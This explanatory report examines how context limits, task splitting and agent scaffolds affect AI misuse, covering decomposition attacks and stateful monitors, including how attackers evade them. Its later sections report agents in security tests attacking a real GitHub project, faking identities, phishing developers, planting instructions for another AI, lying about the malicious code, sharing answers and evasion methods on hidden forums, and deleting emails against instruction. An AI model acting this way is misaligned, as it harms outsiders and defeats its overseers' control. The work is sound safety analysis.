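Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, was among those who doubted that a large organisation of short-lived workers could match one able mind that learns over time. A mathematician who has spent months on a problem may sense which approaches are promising but be unable to explain this to a stranger who has ten minutes. Adding more strangers doesn't obviously help. Seeing how to divide a problem can also require understanding it well, in which case dividing it doesn't save much work.

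### Recursive Language Models

Language models make this much easier to test, since a model can call thousands of fresh copies of itself. Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold that lets a model do this. The scaffold stores the user's entire input outside the model and at first gives the main model only a short description, which includes the input's length and opening words. The model then writes code to search the text, split it into pieces and send them to further model calls, each with its own context.

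The code can run these calls in a loop and store the answers without putting them in the main model's context. After each round, the main model receives only a short extract of what its code printed. The code can also assemble the final answer from stored pieces, so the answer can be longer than the context window.

The main model's context still limits how many rounds it can direct. If each round added 1,000 tokens, GPT-5's 272,000-token window would allow at most 272 rounds. But each round can start any number of further calls.

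Zhang and colleagues compared this scaffold with GPT-5 alone and with an agent that used compaction. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Input (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | With compaction | Recursive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
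| Comparing pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

For the questions across 1,000 documents, the input was at least 22 times the size of GPT-5's context window, and the recursive scaffold cost an average of $0.99 per question. The recursion probably wasn't essential here. A standard coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94.0, slightly better than the recursive scaffold, so most of the benefit came from keeping the text outside the context window.

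Recursion helped much more when the task was to compare pairs. The scaffold scored 43.9 without further model calls, 58.0 when the main model could call others, and 76.0 with three layers of calls. The same coding agent scored 4.8.

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues added a test of long reasoning, with problems whose parts depend on one another. GPT-5.2 averaged 38.7 alone and 50.6 with the scaffold. The scaffold raised its logic score from 53.6 to 86.7 but lowered its maths score from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers gave the model hints about how to divide the problems, its maths score rose to 32.0 and its logic score to 99.0.

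These results partly support both sides of the argument about factored cognition. Dividing a problem can greatly extend what a model can do, but models don't always find a good division on their own. A skilled person who wants to misuse a model could supply one, so a model's weakness at planning protects best against unskilled users. The tests involved only reading and reasoning, with no actions that affected anyone. Zhang and colleagues describe guardrails for such systems as "highly underexplored".

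### A million steps

Small errors also accumulate over long chains of actions. If a model errs on each step independently with probability *e*, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 0.1%, it completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

Voting can make a long series of steps reliable. Suppose five separate contexts attempt each step and the scaffold accepts the majority answer. The step then goes wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong. If each context errs with probability *e* = 0.001, the chance of that is about 10*e*³, or one in 100 million, because there are ten ways to choose three contexts out of five. A million such steps all succeed about 99% of the time.

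| Attempts at each step | 1,000 steps succeed | 1 million steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 37% | Practically never |
| Majority of three | 99.7% | 5% |
| Majority of five | Over 99.99% | 99% |

This takes five times as many calls, which is a modest price for going from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves, but failed almost completely with more disks.

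The system, called MAKER, gave each agent a single move to make. The agent's context contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the agent needed no other history. It answered with its move and the resulting position, which the system passed to the next agent.

Several agents attempted each move independently, and the system accepted the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were too long or misformatted, because these often came from muddled reasoning. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small and cheap model, the system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

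If a single attempt is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). At an error rate of 0.1%, requiring a two-vote lead would give about a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and requiring a three-vote lead would raise that to 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Even if the model were wrong one time in ten, an eight-vote lead would be enough to finish a million steps more than 90% of the time.

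The short contexts helped here. Models become less reliable as their contexts fill up, and voting works best on small steps, where separate attempts are likely to give the same answer. In Meyerson and colleagues' analysis, the cost of reaching a given reliability rises exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each agent. A developer who imposed very short contexts as a safety measure would push users towards this design.

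Meyerson and colleagues argue that dividing work into very small steps could make AI safer, because each agent sees little, people can audit its work, and agents have less opportunity to collude. That might help against a model that misbehaves by itself. But in cases of misuse, the person running the system supplies the harmful plan, and agents that see only one step each may be less able to recognise it.

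The puzzle was unusually easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and a short conventional program could have solved it. They describe the experiment as a test of execution, not of the insight needed to find a plan. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they also let models divide the task and called the results promising.

### Errors that voting cannot remove

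The voting calculation, like the earlier one about human reviewers, assumes that errors are independent. If a model has misunderstood something, five copies of it will probably make the same mistake, so voting is unlikely to correct it.

Even rare shared errors matter in a long chain. If every copy gives the same wrong answer at an average of one step in a million, a million-step task will succeed at most 37% of the time, however many votes the scaffold collects. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, shared errors would have to be rarer than about one in 100 million steps. Meyerson and colleagues found signs of the problem even in their very uniform puzzle, where one move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

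METR's results are further evidence of shared errors. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Voting could help on the tasks with mixed results, but not on those GPT-5 always failed.

The gap between METR's two horizons suggests the same thing. If a model failed at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table above, the 80% horizon is between a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. A likely reason is that some tasks are beyond the model and others are easy for it, whatever their length.

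### Work that is hard to divide or check

METR uses debugging a complex system as its example of a typical long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Breaking into an unfamiliar computer network is probably more like debugging than like moving disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Notes can carry much of the necessary history from one context to the next, but only the part that a person or model wrote down.

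Dividing a task into smaller pieces isn't always better, because information can go missing at each division. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024) recommends testing how far to divide each task, since the right amount depends on the task and its environment.

Some steps are also hard to check. MAKER could count votes because correct moves matched exactly. Two good emails to the same person may have hardly a sentence in common, so voting on them requires a way to judge which ones are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could do this, but then the result depends on the model's judgement, and all the copies may share its weaknesses.

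Judgement is still a weak point for current models. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard it expects of employees.

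For these kinds of work, a limit on context still interrupts the model's understanding of a problem, and the scaffold has to rebuild that understanding from notes. How much this reduces harm depends on how much error the work can contain and still be harmful.

Fraud against many people can succeed despite many errors, because each deception is a separate chain of steps and an error in one doesn't affect the others. Suppose a fraudster targets 300 pensioners and each deception takes 40 steps. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, about 96% of the deceptions would run without an error, enough to cheat 288 people, even though the chance of completing all 12,000 steps perfectly is less than one in 100,000. At an error rate of 1%, the fraudster would still cheat about 200.

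A context limit wouldn't do much to prevent this. If each step added 250 tokens, the full record would come to 3 million tokens, three times the largest Claude window. But each pensioner's record would be only 10,000 tokens, and no context would need to hold more than that.

Mistakes are harder to recover from in an intrusion into a company's network. One conspicuous mistake can alert the defenders, who may then shut out every agent at once.

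## Harmful tasks divided among separate conversations

The short contexts that helped to prevent errors in the Towers of Hanoi experiment can also hide a harmful purpose. If a fraudster splits a plan across separate conversations, each one may contain too little to reveal it. Developers' misuse filters often check the same limited text that the model receives, so they can miss the plan too.

### Ten questions about a party

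Suppose the bookkeeper is about to retire, and a colleague opens ten new chats and asks one question in each:

1. How many people can stand comfortably in a room of 50 square metres?
2. Which cakes are safe for someone with a nut allergy?
3. What songs were popular in 1986?
4. How long does a helium balloon stay up?
5. How do you enlarge an old photograph to poster size?
6. What is a fair way for twelve people to split the cost of a present?
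7. How do you hide one event in a shared calendar?
8. What is a polite excuse for keeping someone at work until six?
9. How much food do thirty people eat at a buffet?
10. What do people write in a card for a colleague who is leaving?

Almost anyone could ask any one of these. All ten together suggest a surprise party.

Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a surprise party, and planners are three times as likely as other users to ask each of ten questions, each in a separate chat. After one question, the chance that the person asking is a planner is about 3 in 100,000. After all ten, if each question counts as independent evidence, the chance is about 37%. But combining the evidence requires knowing that the same person asked all ten questions, so a filter that reads one chat at a time can't get beyond about 3 in 100,000.

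*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which someone splits a robotics project into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions have little in common on the surface, so software that groups similar texts would probably not put them together.

### What a person learns from many answers

Safety tests usually check each output separately for forbidden content. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that this misses much of the danger, because a person can learn something harmful from a set of answers that are each acceptable on their own. They propose measuring what the person has learned.

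Their measure uses a question with a known right answer. If the attacker assigns that answer a probability *p* before talking to the model and *q* afterwards, the leak is *q* × log(*q*/*p*). The ratio *q*/*p* measures how much the attacker's confidence in the right answer has grown. Multiplying by *q* makes the leak small if the attacker still thinks the right answer is unlikely. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the leak is 1.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The value of *q* depends on everything the attacker has read, so the leak is the same whether the model's answers came from one context or fifty.

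To test this, Glukhov and colleagues used small language models as attackers and larger ones, protected by filters, as targets. They chose 744 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that the filters would have blocked if the attacker had asked them directly. Asking related, harmless-looking questions extracted more information than a common type of jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse) and triggered the filters less often. The models were from 2024, so the result describes older systems, and experts had not judged the questions to be explicitly dangerous.

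A provider could in principle cap the total leak, but Glukhov and colleagues argue that any such cap makes the model less useful to honest people. In one of their examples, general advice on gaining an elderly person's trust could help a newly hired carer as much as someone planning fraud.

### Combining models

A person who splits a task can give the parts to different models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who has two models, a stronger one that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that usually complies but can't do the whole task. Anyone can download the weaker model. The attacker can use the models in any order and show either one the other's answers. The attack works when the difficult part of the task is harmless and the harmful part is easy enough for the weaker model.

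In one test, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded about 3% of the time or less alone, but 43% of the time together. Splitting the task but giving every part to the same model barely helped, so the gain came from combining different models. The gain was smaller with other models. Mistral 7B, for example, succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. For hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the better of the two models alone.

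The percentages are rough because Claude 3 Opus also wrote the tasks and GPT-4 graded the results. The models are also long out of date, but the argument depends less on the numbers. The stronger model did only harmless work, so training it to refuse every harmful request would not have prevented the misuse. The final, harmful step took place on a model that the attacker could run privately, where no provider's filter could detect it.

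Combining models helps an attacker only while the weaker model can't do the whole task. Once it can, the attacker doesn't need the stronger model, and no provider's monitoring will help.

### How much splitting helps, and how hard it is to detect

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to measure both. The attacker in this test also has a weak model without safeguards and a strong model with them. The paper defines uplift as the share of harmful tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, minus the share that the weak model completes alone.

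Measuring uplift requires questions that the weak model gets wrong and that the strong model could answer but refuses to. The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions, and only 50 biology questions passed all their filters. The table gives the percentage of these 50 that the attacker answered correctly.

| Strong model | Direct question | Best jailbreak tested | Task splitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
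| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

Splitting made the greatest difference with GPT-5, which refused nearly all of the direct questions and resisted jailbreaks fairly well, but still answered 48% of the smaller questions. The true uplift is smaller than the gap between the columns, because the questions were multiple-choice and the weak model could get some right by guessing. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores are also out of date.

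Liao and colleagues tested more recent models by splitting 600 harmful goals into five questions each. GPT-5.2 fully refused only 1.8% of the questions and partly refused another 19.2%, though a partial refusal can still contain something useful. Within the two model families they compared, larger models' answers tended to help the attacker more once another model had combined them. Language models judged the responses, and some pairs of judges often disagreed.

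Splitting a task has drawbacks for the attacker. Brown and colleagues found that, on questions the strong model was willing to answer, splitting gave worse results than asking directly. A person or another model also has to divide the task sensibly and assemble the answers.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful request as more suspicious than a random harmless one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5. Llama Guard, a standard filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the parts of split tasks.

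### How stateful monitoring works

Stateful monitoring checks each request against the provider's records of earlier ones from other contexts.

A simpler method is to monitor a single conversation as it grows. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026) describes a small model that evaluates each new request together with the earlier ones. The paper's dataset contains 4,634 tasks, and splitting them into harmless-looking steps got past GPT-4o, now an old model, 87% of the time on average. The monitor stopped 93% of the attacks, outperforming Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, and cut costs by 90%. It stayed effective when the researchers mixed in unrelated tasks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports far worse results for its own version of a sequential monitor, which caught 12.1% of successful attacks in role-play conversations and raised false alarms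 in 15.1% of clean ones.

A sequential monitor could recognise the surprise party if all ten questions were in one chat, but if each were in a separate chat, it would assess every question without a record of the earlier ones.

The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues includes a defence that follows a user across chats. It scores every request and keeps the 30 most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a language model reads these together and decides whether the user looks harmful. With Llama 3 70B as that model, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out of the record with harmless questions. But enough harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

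This defence relies on the attacker using one account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who use many accounts. A real espionage campaign had already split its work in 2025. The researchers first built such an attack to run on security exercises. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, divided each exercise among GPT-5.2 sub-agents that didn't know the overall goal. The weaker model solved none of the hard exercises on its own, but 37% to 40% of them when it supervised the sub-agents. A standard monitor that caught nearly all attacks within a single context caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

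Their stateful monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the current context and gives it a suspicion score.
2. Another model converts the context into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related content get similar numbers.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which contain earlier contexts from all accounts. It adds the new context to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close.
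4. If the request is suspicious enough by itself, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious contexts, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to allow the request.

Only a small fraction of requests reach the stateful monitor's last step, so it adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones ten to one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor caught 75% of attacks at a similar rate of false alarms. When the ratio was a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%.

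Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. They also found that it caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to trick a model tend to reuse variations of the same trick, even from new accounts. Brown and colleagues still conclude that stateful monitoring "does not solve distributed misuse", because a determined attacker can disguise the parts well enough to keep them from clustering.

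### Monitoring anonymous traffic

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent a request, so its system has to use the text alone to find the parts of a harmful plan among other users' requests.

TwinGate computes two embeddings for each request. The first represents the request's literal meaning, and the second comes from a model trained to place parts of the same harmful plan close together, even when their topics differ. If a request nearly repeats an earlier one, TwinGate reuses its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second embedding is close enough to that of any earlier request.

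TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful plans while refusing fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A version of the sequential monitor refused more than 10% of harmless requests in the same traffic. TwinGate can't catch the first part of a new plan, because it has nothing to match it with. In one test, it first blocked a request at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% of the time against TwinGate, and 18% of the time when the attacker knew TwinGate's exact internal workings.

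Liao and colleagues' system instead finds earlier questions that may serve the same purpose as the new one, then gives them all to a language model to judge. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, using five earlier questions instead of one raised the share of harmful cases it caught from 52% to 74%. About nine in ten of the cases it flagged were harmful. When the researchers supplied five questions known to come from the same plan, the judge caught 77%, so better searching would have helped only slightly. Most of the remaining failures were errors of judgement.

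### How false alarms grow with traffic

Suppose each of the ten party questions appears in one of every 10,000 unrelated conversations. Someone with 100 past conversations has about a 1% chance of having asked any particular one by coincidence, and practically no chance of having asked all ten. Finding all ten in one account is strong evidence that its owner is planning a party. But in an anonymous pool of a million conversations, each question appears about 100 times. The full set will be there even if nobody is planning a party, and there are 100 billion billion ways to pick one of each. So a monitor for anonymous traffic can't rely on finding a complete set of topics and has to find something else that connects the questions.

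A monitor becomes harder to use as traffic grows, even if its false-alarm rate stays constant. The following table shows a hypothetical example based roughly on TwinGate's results. Each day's traffic contains 100 harmful plans. The monitor catches 76 of them, with one alarm each, and raises false alarms on 0.2% of harmless requests.

| Harmless requests per day | False alarms | Harmful plans caught | Share of alarms that are real |
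| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 200 | 76 | 28% |
| 1 million | 2,000 | 76 | 3.7% |
| 10 million | 20,000 | 76 | 0.4% |
| 100 million | 200,000 | 76 | 0.04% |

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from 10 million requests a day would take more than 200 full-time reviewers. A provider could avoid this work by automatically refusing flagged requests, which would be a small nuisance for most of the people affected. Closing their accounts would be much harder to justify, because only about one in 260 alarms would be a real case.

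The experiments already show this problem on a small scale. In the test by Brown and colleagues with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, there might be 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones. A false-alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

Questions that resemble parts of a plan but have a different purpose make the plan harder to detect than sheer volume of traffic does, though a busier service will also have more of them. A monitor looking for bomb-makers, for example, has to distinguish their questions from those of chemistry students. Liao and colleagues hid parts of known plans among 50,000 real user questions and checked how often the best match for one part was another part of the same plan. Their system got this right about 96% of the time. Adding 24 unrelated plans reduced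 this to 91%, but adding five closely related questions for each part, all with a different purpose, reduced it to 77%.

Monitoring also requires storage. TwinGate could hold 6 million requests on a single 40-gigabyte graphics processor, which covers 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 requests a second, the rate in one of its stress tests. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar requests let the memory cover about four times as much traffic with little loss of performance, even when the attacker spread the parts of a plan as far apart as possible. At ten times as much traffic, performance dropped severely. More hardware would extend the period, but the provider would then hold a searchable record of days or weeks of everyone's requests. Some providers also can't link related requests from business customers.

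### Evidence from fraud tests

Most of these experiments used exam questions or security exercises. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios closer to ordinary crime. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, worked with law enforcement and policy experts on tests of romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of chief executives. Each test was a conversation of twelve requests that covered every stage of the fraud, from planning to finding more victims.

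In 20,088 evaluations, 14 models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases and produced something a criminal could use immediately in 5.6%. The two models whose safeguards had been removed produced immediately usable material in 22.5% of cases.

Half of the requests stated a criminal purpose and half gave an innocent reason. Responses to the innocent versions scored 0.86 points higher on average on a six-point scale for usability. Both versions split the task in the same way and within one conversation, so the difference shows what an attacker gains by hiding the purpose, not what separate conversations would add. Mai and colleagues nonetheless describe it as an effect of splitting the task.

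Single contexts might well add some protection against misuse, because a model that can see the whole conversation sometimes notices where it is heading. In one test, a model refused a request after reasoning that "this progression strongly indicates malicious intent". It could not have seen that progression if each request had been in a separate context. In another run, the same model answered the same request and only noted that the information could be misused.

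These results are reassuring about the advice that models from 2024 and 2025 gave to people who made little effort to get around the safeguards. They are less informative about the fraud against several hundred pensioners, where the fraudster's main problem is the amount of work. The study tested text responses and did not have agents carry out a fraud.

### Evidence from criminals' logs

Direct evidence of what criminals do is rare. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, draws on logs from machines running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed the logs online by mistake.

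Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that some cybercriminals had split risky work across several sessions and files, and that this was effective. Infosecurity Magazine put this finding in its headline, *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, but the original report gives it less prominence. The report lists splitting as one of several methods and gives no figures for how often each occurred. It includes simple, unverified claims to own the targeted equipment among the most common methods.

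The clearest case of task splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran attacks without human involvement. It had more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 sets of instructions for different stages, and no agent was given the full objective. Its operators used the same design that Brown and colleagues tested in the laboratory to break into a series of victims' systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that the models had refused anything.

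In other cases, the safeguards failed even though the model had enough information. One operator was sending email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first described the plan as close to phishing, then withdrew the objection when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were former users of the service. Another operator was building software to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly as the purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Stateful monitoring would not necessarily have helped in either case, because the model already had access to all the warning signs.

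The logs come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, so they may overrepresent crude methods. Someone who splits tasks carefully across accounts is probably also more careful with records. Talos found that skill made a large difference. Novices produced working tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built sophisticated systems for finding and exploiting security flaws.

Refusals didn't always end an attack. One operator looking for weaknesses in cryptocurrency apps spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept objecting. The operator then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work quickly.

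## What tools and scaffolds add to a model's reach

Anyone who splits a task across separate chats has to carry the answers from one chat to the next, either by hand or with software. A scaffold with tools overcomes the limit of a single context in three ways: tool calls let the model's text affect the world, the files and messages left behind serve as memory for later contexts, and the scaffold restarts the model when a context ends.

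In the clearest examples from 2026, people gave an agent a legitimate task and it did something they had not asked for. These are cases of model behaviour, not misuse, but the same software would work just as well for a user who wanted the harm.

### From text to effects

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well agents could break into simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute did 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

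Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent looking for a way into the simulated network searched GitHub, a website where programmers publish and edit code, and chose a project unrelated to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the developer's email domain also appeared in records on the agent's test machine, so the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the project would give it control of one of its targets.

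The agent offered the project a bug fix with malicious code hidden in it. It then created a second user to praise the fix, emailed developers under false names and planted instructions for one developer's AI coding assistant.

All of these steps were text. In a plain chat they would have been drafts that a person would have had to post. Here the scaffold carried out the tool calls, and nobody at AISI reviewed the messages before they went out.

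Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned publicly that the fix contained malware. The agent responded by altering the code and claiming that the malicious part was an accident. It also posted a defence from its second account. A summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, shows that it timed this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in his own sandbox, to which the agent briefly gained access, and confirmed that it was malicious. The project's maintainer then rejected the fix. Carrier Management (2026) reports that GitHub later suspended the fake accounts.

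GitHub's system for proposed changes is a human checkpoint, because new code waits until a maintainer accepts it. In this case third parties ran the checkpoint, and the people running the agent had none of their own. The checkpoint worked, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance". The emails reached the developers without passing through any checkpoint.

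AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. Its monitoring had detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended way into the network, which may have led agents to try other routes. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs without that mistake.

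### Files and accounts as memory

AISI kept the runs separate, so an agent in one run should have had no information about the others. But one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with any other agent on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, which draws on AISI's technical report, describes an agent that wrote rules for the others. The agent advised them on how to avoid using up a shared allowance of requests and asked them to post any solutions they found. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post about the incident, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent found a login credential that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public, which would mean that one developer's model helped another's.

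Schuurmans' proof showed how much a model with a bounded context gains from an outside memory, but a researcher had built that memory and the program that connected it to the model. In AISI's tests, the agents used a public website as the memory and connected themselves to it through ordinary tool calls.

A useful note can also be short enough to fit in even a tiny context. A login credential may take up fewer than a hundred tokens, yet it gives the next agent an account that took many steps to create.

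Switching off a product's memory feature achieves little if the agent can still write to a place that a later context will read. A fraudster emailing several hundred pensioners would hardly need notes, because the emails already record what each pensioner has been told. A new context can read one exchange, write the next reply and then end.

People can create this kind of memory by accident. After the February 2026 exercise in which Claude sent out an employee's login credentials, Anthropic staff shared the prompt in the company's chat to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the instructions.

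Anthropic also warns that agents are carrying more and more of their context over from earlier sessions. If a malicious instruction gets into saved notes or a shared folder, it loads again every time the agent starts.

### Contexts that influence one another

A much larger case of this occurred at OpenAI in June and July 2026, again during security tests and without anyone asking for it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI Safety* (2026) reports that some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them joined the attack.

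The agents were trying to find the answers to their test. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then justified doing so by citing what another agent had done. A message from another context had weakened a restriction that the agent correctly understood.

OpenAI's agents also took over a little-used German-language programming wiki, according to TechSpot, which cites Reuters. They used it for around six weeks to share answers and ways to avoid detection. Outside researchers uncovered this months later and reconstructed about 18,000 posts.

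Shared messages can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around some restriction. The chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. If the agents are isolated, one gets around the restriction on average. If the first to succeed tells all the others and they copy it, the average rises to about 630. A safety estimate based on testing agents one at a time would not account for this increase.

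Agents don't always cooperate in this way. Each incident in Anthropic's assessment of its security tests involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents. Those instances still took offensive actions against real systems, so isolating agents from each other solves only part of the problem.

### An instruction lost in compaction

A context limit should at least stop the work when the context is full. Compaction lets the work continue, but it may drop a restriction that the user set.

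In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post that Willison reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails. She sent several messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

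This explanation comes from Yue, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user instead suspected standing instructions that told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

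Either way, Yue's rule was only a sentence in the agent's context, though it looked like a human checkpoint. Apparently no software made the agent wait. A permission prompt would have stayed in force after compaction, because the scaffold applies it to each tool call regardless of what the context contains.

Instructions can also go missing when a main agent passes work to a sub-agent, which mostly sees what the main agent writes for it. Anthropic warns that when the sub-agent reports back, the main agent may trust the report more than it would trust the raw material. The main agent could then give a malicious instruction from a web page more weight because it came through the sub-agent.

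### What a summary carries forward

Compaction also contributed to the July attack on the GitHub project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the summary of the agent's work used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. An agent starting a new context from this summary therefore began with a false picture of its situation.

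The AISI researchers tested how much the summary mattered. They had the record of the run summarised up to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code, and replaced the misleading words. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued from there for up to 50 turns, using simulated tools that had no internet access.

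When the researchers asked the model about the attack, about four clarifications were usually enough for it to answer that the attack would harm a real person. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Compaction can therefore lose an instruction or preserve a false assumption, and a model may disregard a correct instruction even when the summary keeps it. In real use, a rule like this would often be in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might follow it more reliably.

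Järviniemi and colleagues also ran a broader test with 100 simulated scenarios. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and no compaction took place after that. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer.

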